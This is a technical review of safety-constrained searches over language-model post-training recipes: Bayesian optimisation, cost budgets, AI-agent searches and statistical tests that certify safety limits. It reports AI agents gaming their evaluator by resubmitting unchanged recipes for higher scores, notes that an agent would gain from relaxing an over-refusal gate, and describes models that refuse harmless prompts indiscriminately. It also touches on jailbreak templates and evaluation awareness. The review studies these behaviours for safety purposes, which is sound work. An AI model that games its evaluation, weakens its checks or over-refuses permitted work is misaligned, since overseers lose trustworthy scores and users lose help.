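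*Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (Chwa, Wu and Lu, 2026) applies early stopping to SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Its method, AutoPipe, searches 34,992 combinations of nine settings. These include the base model, both learning rates and a reinforcement-learning setting called beta, presumably the KL coefficient, with values of 0, 0.05 and 0.1. AutoPipe uses 600 configurations tried on other datasets to learn how to rank configurations for a new dataset, and a Gaussian process then learns where the ranking is wrong. Each trial stops halfway through SFT, before any reinforcement learning, and a second model predicts the final score from early signals such as the loss. After 15 trials, the developer trains the selected configuration in full.

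| Method | Average accuracy on medical questions | Cost in H200 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One random configuration | 0.362 | 4.5 |
| Best guess from history, no new trials | 0.557 | 6.4 |
| Random search, 15 full runs | 0.573 | 61.7 |
| RGPE, the best full-run method | 0.599 | 75.6 |
| Other methods with early stopping | 0.510–0.539 | 6.0–9.0 |
| AutoPipe | 0.594 | 9.5 |

AutoPipe came close to the best full-run method with about an eighth of the compute. Early stopping alone was not enough to achieve this, since the other early-stopped methods did worse than relying on past results alone. Stopping at a quarter of SFT instead of half reduced AutoPipe's accuracy to 0.561. The search space contained base models from 1 to 8 billion parameters, so some of the gain over a random configuration may come from picking a larger model.

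These compute figures exclude the runs that produced the history. If those 600 runs took about four hours each, as the random search's did, they used roughly 2,500 GPU-hours. AutoPipe saves 52 to 66 hours per new dataset compared with the random search and RGPE, so it would take around 40 datasets to save as much compute as the history used. A laboratory that has kept its old training logs already has a history, but only for the scores it measured at the time. If it never recorded over-refusal, it would have to find the old models and test them again.

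### Small stand-in models and value per unit cost

A developer can also search with a smaller model and apply the result to a larger one. Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixture Optimization*, treat model size and training length as choices that the search makes for every trial. Write w for the data mixture, m for the model size, z for the number of training steps and c(m, z) for the cost. The next trial is the one with the highest expected improvement per unit cost:

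EI(w, m, z) / c(m, z)

The surrogate's kernel is a product of three kernels, one each for mixture, size and training length. A result therefore most affects the surrogate's predictions for trials that are close to it in all three.

Suppose a full trial costs $10 and has an expected improvement of 0.04, while a small one costs $1 and has an expected improvement of 0.01. The expected improvement per dollar is 0.004 for the full trial and 0.010 for the small one, so the search picks the small trial. If each trained model also needs a $5 safety test, the scores become 0.0027 for the full trial and 0.0017 for the small one, and the search picks the full trial. A developer who leaves the safety test out of the cost c would therefore run too many small trials. With safety limits, the score's numerator would also include the probability of meeting them.

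Yen and colleagues trained 472 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters on mixtures of five text sources, for 196 steps each. A predictor fitted to half of the largest models' runs explained 68% of the variation in the other half's loss on scientific papers. Adding the 700-million-parameter runs raised this to 92%, and adding all the smaller ones gave 93%. The most useful smaller models were therefore those closest in size to the target, which also take the most compute to train. The best mixture changed with model size, so using the one that worked best for the smallest models would have been a mistake.

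They then fitted a simulator to the 472 runs and compared the methods on it. Their search found the best configuration 2.6 times as fast as a multi-fidelity method restricted to full-size models and 3.3 times as fast as random search. These searches trained no new models, so the speedups depend on the simulator. Chew and colleagues also tested trials that use less compute in BoLT and found that performance could depend heavily on how strongly the acquisition function discounts trials that use more. They know of no principled way to set the discount.

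Wen, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *MixAtlas*, used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to choose data for 7-billion-parameter models that read both images and text, and they also trained the larger models. One search used 50 small runs to set the shares of five kinds of task, such as captioning and reading text in images. Another used 200 small runs to set the shares of ten kinds of image. The acquisition function was μ(w) + κσ(w), which favours mixtures whose predicted score is high or still uncertain.

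For Qwen2-7B, the chosen task mixture averaged 50.7 over ten benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for equal shares. For Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 54.3, compared with 52.5 for the best alternative, but it scored 61.7 on MMBench, a broad benchmark on which another mixture scored 72.8. Wen and colleagues mention that users could set constraints on individual benchmarks during the search, but they did not test this.

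The results for image types are harder to trust because the scores for the two 7-billion-parameter models are within 0.2 points of each other on eight of the ten benchmarks. Such close scores would be surprising for different base models and may be a reporting error.

### Getting more from each trial

Choosing trials well saves money without shortening the runs or shrinking the model. Wen and colleagues compared their Gaussian process search with RegMix, which fits a regression to its trials and picks the mixture with the highest prediction. Each method had 50 small runs. On Qwen2-7B, the RegMix mixture averaged 46.5, slightly worse than equal shares and four points below the mixture from the Gaussian process. The methods differed in both their surrogate and their choice of trials, so the comparison does not show which mattered more. In BoLT, on the problem of balancing three scores, a Bayesian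 method running one trial per round matched an evolutionary method running 50 per round.

Model merging goes further and removes training from the trial altogether. A developer who has already trained several models from the same starting point can average their weights:

θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + …, with the shares a₁, a₂, … summing to one

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the existing models. Trying new shares takes a little arithmetic and one round of evaluation. Chew and colleagues cite Jang and colleagues (2024), who used Bayesian optimization with several objectives to choose such shares together with the training hyperparameters. Trials that change the hyperparameters still need training, so the full saving applies only to a search over the shares alone.

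### A worked budget

The following budget combines published training costs with assumed evaluation costs. Fifteen full runs in AutoPipe's random search took about four H200-hours each, or about $8 per run at the $2 per GPU-hour that the Olmo 3 developers quoted. Supervised fine-tuning of their 32-billion-parameter model cost about $18,000 for each learning rate. The budget assumes that a short run costs a tenth as much as a full one, as in JoBS.

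Suppose the safety evaluation uses one model to play the user in 500 five-turn conversations and another to judge the transcripts. If the two models together read 11,000 tokens (word pieces) per conversation and write 700, the evaluation costs about $15 at prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The table excludes the cost of performance tests and of generating the candidate model's replies.

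| | Small model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Full run | $8 | $18,000 |
| Short run | $0.80 | $1,800 |
| Full trials, no safety evaluation | 125 | 55 |
| Short trials, no safety evaluation | 1,250 | 555 |
| Full trials with safety evaluation | 43 | 55 |
| Short trials with safety evaluation | 63 | 550 |

For the small model, the safety evaluation costs nearly twice as much as the training, so the same budget covers only about one and a half times as many short trials as full ones, instead of ten times as many. If JoBS needed safety scores at all four early checkpoints, each short trial would cost about $61, and $1,000 would cover only 16 of them, compared with 43 full trials. Chen and colleagues count their budget in training steps, which leaves out the cost of safety evaluation.

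A quick first test would help more. If a $2 test with single questions ruled out half of the small models, the average trial would cost $17.50 and the budget would cover 57 trials. For the large model, even $500 of automated testing would add less than 3% to the cost of a full run, so the developer could use many more conversations and get a more precise safety score. Human attack testing could make evaluation a larger share of the cost, because it does not get cheaper as the price of computing falls.

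### Which savings carry over to safety

When the goal is to maximise performance, low-compute trials only have to rank configurations in roughly the right order. Wen and colleagues state this as the key assumption behind using small models, and Chew and colleagues judged their emulators by rank correlation for the same reason. When there is a safety limit, trials must also accurately predict the value being limited. Suppose three recipes give harmful-answer rates of 2%, 3% and 4% on a small model and 4%, 6% and 8% on a large one. The order is the same, but under a 5% limit all three pass on the small model and only one passes on the large model.

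A small model may also score low on harmful answers because it does not know enough to give them, so the same recipe could be unsafe on a larger model. A developer can train a few recipes at both sizes and let the surrogate learn the difference, which the three-part kernel does in principle. But Yen and colleagues also built in a trend for performance to improve with model size and training length, and developers cannot assume such a trend for harmful answers. They would need to test directly whether safety gains carry over to larger models.

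Over-refusal in a partly trained model can also be a poor guide to over-refusal in the finished model. During training, it rose and then fell in one of Zbib and colleagues' models but roughly halved in another. A predictor like the one in JoBS could learn such patterns from full training runs, but 30 runs may not be enough when repeated runs of the same recipe also differ.

Prediction error also matters more near a limit. Suppose the limit on harmful answers is 5% and a short run predicts a final rate of 4%. With a test error of one point, the chance of being under the limit is 84%. Adding an independent prediction error of two points lowers that chance to 67%. The developer would need to finish training the most promising models and test them again before choosing one.

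AutoPipe's short runs look least suitable for assessing safety, since they end before reinforcement learning begins. In Latif and colleagues' Olmo models, the data and rewards used in reinforcement learning greatly changed the unsafe rates, which a measurement taken during SFT cannot capture. AutoPipe also relies on signals such as the training loss, which Joshi and colleagues found could not identify the runs with catastrophic forgetting. Chwa and colleagues themselves warn that early signals may be only weakly related to results after reinforcement learning.

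Methods for choosing trials better are the easiest to carry over to searches with safety constraints, because they don't assume that results from small or partly trained models hold for the final one. Merging has the same advantage, since every trial produces a complete, full-size model that the developer can test directly. It could suit a developer who has one model that refuses reliably and another that is more helpful. Kim and colleagues' experiments with averaging weights during training suggest that the trade-off between reliable refusal and helpfulness can be favourable, at least for Llama 2. They did not merge finished models, though, so a developer would still have to check that a merged model's refusals change gradually as the proportions of the two models change.

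## Searches and selections scored on safety

No published study appears to run constrained or safe Bayesian optimization over post-training recipes with limits on safety metrics. A company may have run such a search without publishing it, or a paper may describe one in other terms. Recent papers that combine language model training with safety constraints apply the constraints within a single training run. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) presents a method that adjusts each training step to limit the chance that fine-tuning makes a model less safe than a reference model. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a separate constraint for each training example, such as a minimum probability for the correct response.

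The first method kept harm at or near the lowest level in nearly every comparison across three models and three tasks, with a modest loss of task accuracy. But it measures safety by how well the model predicts a fixed set of safety examples, and in one of the Manacá training runs, a score of that kind improved without making the model refuse harmful requests.

Two other projects did search over whole configurations and scored them partly on safety. One used Bayesian optimization but didn't change any model's weights. The other retrained models but relied on AI agents to choose the recipes.

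### Tuning a system around fixed models

Barker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, tuned question-answering systems that use retrieval-augmented generation. These systems find relevant passages in a document and give them to a language model, which writes the answer. The search covered seven settings, including which of four language models to use, the length and number of passages, and how random the model's wording is. The four objectives were cost, response time, "safety" and "alignment". Safety is a score from 0 to 100 for how well the passages support the answer's claims, and alignment is a similar score for helpfulness, so neither covers harmful requests.

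The search looked for the Pareto frontier, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on one score without doing worse on another. It measured progress by hypervolume, the volume between the frontier and a reference point of minimum acceptable scores. With only safety and alignment, and a reference point of 50 on each, a configuration that scores 98.1 on safety and 61.3 on alignment covers a rectangle of 48.1 by 11.3, or about 544. Adding one that scores 87.8 and 62.0 extends the area by only 26. The search set no safety limit, but the reference point works like a loose set of limits, because a configuration that scores 49 on safety adds nothing, however helpful its answers are. The developer still has to pick one configuration from the frontier.

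Barker and colleagues ran each search with five random seeds. Each run had 50 trials, and the first 20 were spread evenly over the settings. On both a financial and a medical document, Bayesian optimization reached a larger hypervolume than random or evenly spread trials, and the version designed for noisy scores did best. On the financial questions, the safest configuration scored 98.1 for safety and cost $585 per million queries, while the cheapest scored 81.6 and cost $91. The algorithm picks the final configuration by its scores on the test questions, so those scores are not an independent check. The financial test set had only 20 questions.

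The results show that 50 trials can be enough to tune a language model system on several noisy scores. They provide little evidence about whether a surrogate can predict how retraining changes refusals. A trial took minutes, and safety and alignment usually rose together, so they conflicted mainly with cost and speed. In post-training, by contrast, reducing harmful answers often increases over-refusal.

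### AI agents that search for safer recipes

The closest published case to a safety-constrained search over recipes is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. It used teams of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read earlier research and its team's results, wrote a training program, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submitted the model to a separate evaluator, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The agents worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They could change almost anything about the training, but could not use benchmark data or train a model to imitate a stronger one.

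The search maximises safety and constrains capability, which reverses the roles in the formal problem given earlier. For each safety benchmark b, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new model has closed:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents try to maximise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks:

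S = (closed(1) · closed(2) · … · closed(n))^(1/n)

If a recipe closes 90%, 50% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean, S, is 36%. S is zero if any benchmark stays at or below the baseline. S therefore favors recipes that improve every benchmark, but it doesn't limit how often a model can behave unsafely. For example, if the original model behaves unsafely in 40% of tests and a recipe closes 60% of the gap to zero, the new model still behaves unsafely in 16%.

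To protect capability, the evaluator gives each model 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts that test whether it follows instructions exactly. It rejects the model if the 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lies entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 prompts and a score near 70%, each interval extends about 6 points either way, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this rule misses drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected recipes, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them.

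The gate accepts a model unless the data show that it is worse, while the rule from Gelbart and colleagues requires high confidence that the model meets the limit. A smaller test makes a bad model more likely to pass the gate, so a developer should not copy this design for a limit on harmful answers.

For the final tests, Chen and colleagues took the leading recipes for each failure and selected the one that scored best on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Because that benchmark influenced the choice, they kept a further test, an auditing tool called Petri, which they did not use to make any choice in the main study. In a Petri audit, one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10.

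### What the agents found

The agents tried roughly 150 to 220 recipes for each of nine failures and 44 for reward hacking. The table gives the geometric mean for the best recipe that passed the capability gate, and the larger model on which Chen and colleagues later tried the selected recipe.

| Failure | Safety gap closed | Model used in the search | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) | 96% | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B |
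| Deception | 82% | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | Olmo 3 7B |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo 3 7B | Phi-4 14B |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | Phi-4 14B |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 14B |
| Hallucination (unsupported claims) | 40% | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
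| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo 3 7B | Phi-4 14B |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B |

On the held-out benchmarks, the top-ranked recipe beat the original model for all ten failures. The selected recipes also did better in Petri audits of one, three and five turns, for almost every combination of failure and audit length.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The best agent recipe beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the safety researchers could not test or revise their ideas, and because the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it too high on average.

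A higher rank in the search did not always mean a better audit result. Chen and colleagues audited four recipes from different points in the ranking for each of two failures. On deception, where lower is safer, the original model scored 7.5, a recipe from the bottom of the ranking 8.1, one from the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores in the same order were 8.7, 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Eight recipes are limited evidence, but if the pattern holds, a developer gains little from pursuing the highest score and could spend the last part of the budget testing a few good candidates more thoroughly.

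A monitor confirmed 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 recipes. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged recipe, hoping for a higher score by chance. Only one cheat reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues selected none of them. Resubmitting could improve a recipe's rank because the ranking used each raw score. If repeated scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five is on average about 3.5 points above the true value. A surrogate instead combines repeated measurements of a configuration, so its estimate tends to get closer to the true value.

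### When the search optimises one benchmark

Chen and colleagues ran a prompt-injection team on only one benchmark to test whether using several mattered. The team's best recipe closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it widened the gap by 11.9% on a second and closed only 2.0% on a third. They conclude that the recipe was specific to the benchmark it was optimised on. However, their plot shows that it also closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out benchmark, which tests models that use tools. The recipe therefore generalised to one of three unseen benchmarks, and a developer could not have known in advance which one.

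A larger experiment on jailbreaks used three teams of eight agents, with each team optimising for a different benchmark. The median agent's best recipe closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on its team's benchmark. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning recipe on three other tests, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of these tests may check for over-refusal, in which case the small average change might hide a safety gain offset by more refusals of harmless prompts.

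Optimising one benchmark also rewarded models for refusing indiscriminately. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, recipes that failed the over-refusal gate closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. On StrongREJECT, another such set, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. Some rejected models answered as few as 6% of harmless prompts, when the requirement was 58%. A search without an over-refusal limit would have chosen such models.

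### Over-refusal as the deciding limit

The same conflict appeared when agents worked on ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on the 32-billion-parameter GLM-4 and another 12 on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Each submitted model went through 548 Petri conversations, and its Petri ratings determined its score. A plain geometric mean would have been zero whenever one behaviour failed to improve, so they used

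S = (m/10) · (geometric mean of the gaps closed on the m behaviours that improved)

Closing 40% of the gap on five behaviours therefore earns the same 20% as closing 20% on all ten.

Chen and colleagues added four checks to the evaluator, which rejected models that produced incoherent text, got significantly worse on any of the ten behaviours, refused measurably more harmless requests than the original, or showed more evaluation awareness (signs of recognising a test).

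In the GLM-4 run, the best model that passed every gate scored 21.6%, while the best overall scored 48.0% and failed on over-refusal. In the Qwen run, the best accepted model scored 38.7% and the best overall scored 54.4%. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in the GLM-4 run and 84 of the 90 in the Qwen run. The ten safety goals conflicted much less with each other, and 116 of the 340 models in the GLM-4 run improved on all ten behaviours.

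Both winners were right at the over-refusal limit. On a scale where 1 means no unjustified refusals, the GLM-4 winner scored 1.047, with an interval from 1.024 to 1.071. The evaluator would have rejected it if the lower end had been above 1.024. A constrained search should produce winners at the limit when more safety requires more refusals, and the proof for COBALT excludes this situation. Because the winners are so close to the limit, measurement noise partly determines which model wins.

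The GLM-4 run had about 16,000 GPU-hours available for training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $32,000, or $95 per scored model, not counting the agents and the audits. Many companies could afford a search with a surrogate at this scale.

### A trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some alignment-related training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. Sonnet 5 could create datasets but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. As in the larger open-model runs, the gates rejected any dataset that significantly worsened one of the ten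 failures or increased over-refusal or evaluation awareness.

The comparison probably overstates how well the search did. The agent was optimising its Petri score, so Petri was not an independent test, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 measurements. The trial covered only ten failures, while the released model's training also had other goals. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which considerably changed the safety of the Olmo models.

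Even so, the trial shows that a developer can run a safety search with about 50 full-size candidates on a model near the frontier. Bayesian optimization often works with that many candidates. Because only the data varied, a developer could run a similar trial using a surrogate model to choose the shares of several datasets.

### Fixed safety weights and changes in model size

Developers can also set the amount of safety training in advance. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection AI trained one model for capability and another for safety and alignment, then trained the final model to combine their behaviour. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the safety model's supervised fine-tuning data. Safety tasks had a fixed 5% weight in its reinforcement learning, with five harmful requests for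 every harmless one. The report's account of this training gives no results for other weights, so readers cannot tell whether a search would have found better ones.

Reinforcement learning raised the supervised fine-tuned model's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% and reduced its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, both in relative terms. Combining the two models then lowered refusal by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%, leaving refusal about 3.5% higher and compliance about 1.6% lower than after supervised fine-tuning. A search that measured safety just after reinforcement learning would have greatly overestimated how often the final model refuses harmless requests. In the developer's own tests, the released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

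In early versions of Beam, Reflection AI also increased the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or recipe. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and the share of harmful requests handled safely fell by 3.1%. Changes of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose the smaller model refused 18% of harmless requests and answered 4% of harmful ones. The larger model would then refuse about 9% and answer about 7%. If the limits were 10% on over-refusal and 5% on harmful answers, the smaller model would fail only the over-refusal limit, while the larger would meet that limit but answer too many harmful requests.

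The automated researchers' recipes give more encouraging evidence about transfer. Chen and colleagues used the recipes selected on small models to retrain models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, several of them from different families, and the safety gains on the held-out benchmarks remained. But they compared each larger model before and after training, which does not show that the best recipe on the small model was also the best on the large one, or that the large one would meet a fixed limit.

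The Beam results also suggest that a surrogate fitted to data from both model sizes should learn a separate adjustment for size for each safety measure, because harmful answers and over-refusal can move in opposite directions as the model grows.

### Agents and surrogates as searchers

AI agents can search a much wider space than standard Bayesian optimization because they can write new training programs, while a Gaussian process needs every configuration as a list of settings fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues tested how much this freedom mattered for sycophancy. When agents could only choose and mix public data for supervised fine-tuning, their best recipe closed 6.0% of the gap. When they could create data, it closed 4.5%. When they could also train the model to match the response probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, it closed 18.7%, and without restrictions it closed 26.4%. Each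 condition had only one run, but the differences suggest that no search over data mixtures alone would have come close to the best recipe.

The agents used little of this freedom once they had found a promising approach. On sycophancy, 98% of their recipes used the same basic training method, and on power seeking 95% did. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) reports that CMA-ES, an older search method that repeatedly samples around its best results, can find unusual settings that a language model would not suggest. Language models, in turn, provide useful information about how settings interact.

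Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs directly with classical search algorithms in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* Each method had 24 hours of GPU time to tune a language model with about 50 million parameters, using five-minute training runs. Most methods adjusted a fixed set of 14 settings, while some agents could edit the training code. The score was prediction loss (lower is better), which started at about 0.991. Configurations that needed too much memory failed, so the search also had a feasibility limit.

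| Search method | Best loss | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent adjusting 14 settings (Qwen3.5 27B) | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Agent editing code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimization | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that classical methods beat agents, but TPE and the best agent effectively tied. The gap between them is a tenth of the variation between seeds. The combined method, in which the language model could override CMA-ES on 30% of trials, did best. Newer models may do better than Opus 4.6.

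The agent that adjusted the 14 settings rarely ran out of memory, but it stayed near its starting point and barely improved. SafeOpt also makes little progress from its starting point when its confidence intervals are too wide. Another method, which used a language model as the surrogate, ran out of memory in 48% of trials despite having all the earlier results. Memory use is also easier to predict than refusals, so these results are a warning to developers who plan to rely on an agent alone to stay within a safety limit.

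The evidence does not clearly show whether the automated researchers or Bayesian searches need fewer trials. The automated researchers reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, or after roughly 40 recipes for most failures. Many Bayesian searches use a similar number of trials, but nobody has compared the two approaches on the same safety task.

The clearest advantage of a surrogate model is that it estimates uncertainty. Constrained expected improvement and SafeOpt both depend on these estimates, and an agent that works from a list of past scores cannot reliably calculate them.

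*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) combines agent-directed search with Bayesian optimization. The agent directs the search and can accept, change or ignore suggestions from a surrogate model. It matched the best standard Bayesian optimization without prior knowledge of the problem, and did better when given useful knowledge described in words. The agent can also change the problem during the search, for example by turning an objective into a constraint.

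A developer tuning for safety could first let agents search for a good training method, then use constrained Bayesian optimization to set the method's learning rate, KL coefficient and data shares. But the agents should not be able to change the limits or the evaluator. In the GLM-4 run, removing the over-refusal gate would have more than doubled the best score, so an agent judged on that score would have a strong incentive to relax the gate.

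## Statistical tests of whether a chosen model meets its limits

A safety score is an estimate. A model that gives harmful answers to 2% of the prompts in one set might do so for 6% in another. To certify a model, the developer tests it on fresh prompts and accepts it only if a model that broke a limit would rarely score so well. Before the test, the developer chooses δ, the maximum allowed probability of accepting a model that breaks a limit, which is often 5%.

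### Where the noise comes from

A safety score depends partly on chance, through the choice of test prompts, the sampling of answers, the judge's verdicts and the random seed used in training. A larger test reduces the error from prompts and answers, but not the error from the judge or the seed.

New prompts usually reduce the error more than repeated answers to the same prompts. With n prompts and m answers to each, the variance of the measured rate is

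V_between / n + V_within / (n · m)

V_between is the variance in the chance of a harmful answer from one prompt to another, and V_within is the average variance among answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer to 90% of prompts and gives a harmful answer to the other 10% half the time, so its true rate is 5%. With 500 prompts and one answer to each, the standard error is 0.97 percentage points. Sampling 20 answers to each of the 500 prompts reduces it only to 0.69 points, while sampling one answer to each of 10,000 different prompts reduces it to 0.22.

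Sampling several answers to each prompt helps to find prompts that only sometimes produce harmful answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging each prompt by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe. Of the prompts that an attacker could exploit by asking repeatedly, 69% produced a harmful answer within five attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 23% of the time. A developer who worries about persistent users could therefore count a prompt as a failure if any of five answers is harmful.

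The judge can affect the result more than the size of the test. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge the same set of answers from six models to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful-answer rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and changes in surface wording alone moved it by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%, but it would still meet a 5% limit under some versions and exceed it under others. Most of the disagreement came from copyright requests, where the rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. Zhang did not compare the verdicts with human labels, so the results do not show which wording is most accurate.

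A judge that misses harmful answers also makes a model look safer than it is. If a judge catches 80% of harmful answers and flags no harmless ones, a model that gives harmful answers 6.25% of the time appears to do so 5% of the time. The developer can correct for this by lowering the limit on the judged rate from 5% to 4%, but needs human labels to measure the 80%.

Training seeds add variation between models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tested Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 440 harmful requests after fine-tuning each on two instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination. In the most extreme case, the share of requests Llama complied with ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. Random sampling of the answers would typically produce a range of no more than about 5 points among five runs, so a range of 9 points suggests that the trained models differed.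 But this was the widest range among many comparisons, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect of the seed. Testing the same model five times also gave different scores, which generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained three 1-billion-parameter models on each of 25 pretraining datasets. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, and tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in how often a model answered, the particular pretraining run 32%, and the post-training seed 19%, so about half the variance came from chance differences between runs of the same recipe. These shares are uncertain, with an interval of 11% to 37% for the post-training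 seed, and could be different if the post-training mixture were varied instead of the pretraining data.

### One trained model or the recipe that made it

A test on a finished model certifies only that model. If the developer trains again with the same recipe but a different random seed, the new model isn't certified. This doesn't matter if the developer releases the exact model that passed, but it does if they want to reuse the recipe, for example as the starting point for a safe search.

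To certify a recipe, the developer has to train several models with it. If five models all meet the limits, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 45% of future models from that recipe will break a limit. Lowering the 45% to 5% takes 59 models without a failure.

Assuming that the rates follow a normal distribution across seeds lets a developer learn more from a few runs, but five runs still give limited information. Suppose five models have an average harmful-answer rate of 4.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the tests are large enough that their measurement error is negligible. The developer can then be 95% confident that the recipe's average rate is below 4.5%, but can be equally confident only that 95% of future models will have rates below 6.1%. If the limit is 5%, the developer can conclude that the recipe meets it on average, but not that any single model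 from the recipe will.

Attack test results also carry over better between models that share a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts that wrap a harmful request. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining runs. A developer who retrains from the same base model can therefore start with the attacks that worked before. A new base model needs a new search for attacks, even if its training data and safety training are the same.

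### How many prompts a test needs

When a judge marks each answer as harmful or not, the developer can use an exact binomial test. The p-value is the probability that a model exactly at the limit would give at most as many harmful answers as the tested model did. The model passes if the p-value is at most δ.

With a 5% limit, four harmful answers to 200 prompts give a p-value of 0.026, so a single model tested once passes at δ = 0.05. With five harmful answers, the p-value is 0.062 and the model fails, even though its measured rate is 2.5%.

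A test needs the fewest prompts if it passes a model only when there are no failures. A model whose true failure rate equals the limit τ would have no failures on n prompts with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/τ, so no failures on n prompts bounds the true rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. A 5% limit needs at least 59 prompts, a 1% limit 299, and a 0.1% limit about 3,000. However, a model that meets its limit can easily fail such a small test. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would give at least one harmful answer to 3,000 prompts 78% of the time.

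Researchers who study misaligned models often have to classify models near a threshold using few answers. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) called a model dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and repeated each training run with three seeds. With 72 answers and a true rate of 6%, the measured rate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, and each answer changes it by 1.4 points. In one experiment, the paper's monitor, which predicts misalignment from a model's internal activity, missed six dangerous versions. All six had measured rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, close enough to the threshold that a 72-answer test could easily mislabel them.

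Nghiem and colleagues left out refusals, code and incoherent text when calculating the rate, so a model that refuses more gets a noisier score. The judges GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on whether a model was dangerous in all 36 runs compared, although their ratings of individual answers sometimes differed.

For graded scores between 0 and 1, a developer can use a p-value from Hoeffding's inequality:

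p = exp(−2n · (τ − ĝ)²)

where ĝ is the measured average and lies below τ. It works for any such score but is very weak when failures are rare. For four harmful answers in 200 prompts, it gives 0.70 instead of 0.026. Certifying a 0.1% limit with no failures would take about 1.5 million prompts instead of 3,000, so a developer with yes/no verdicts should use the binomial test.

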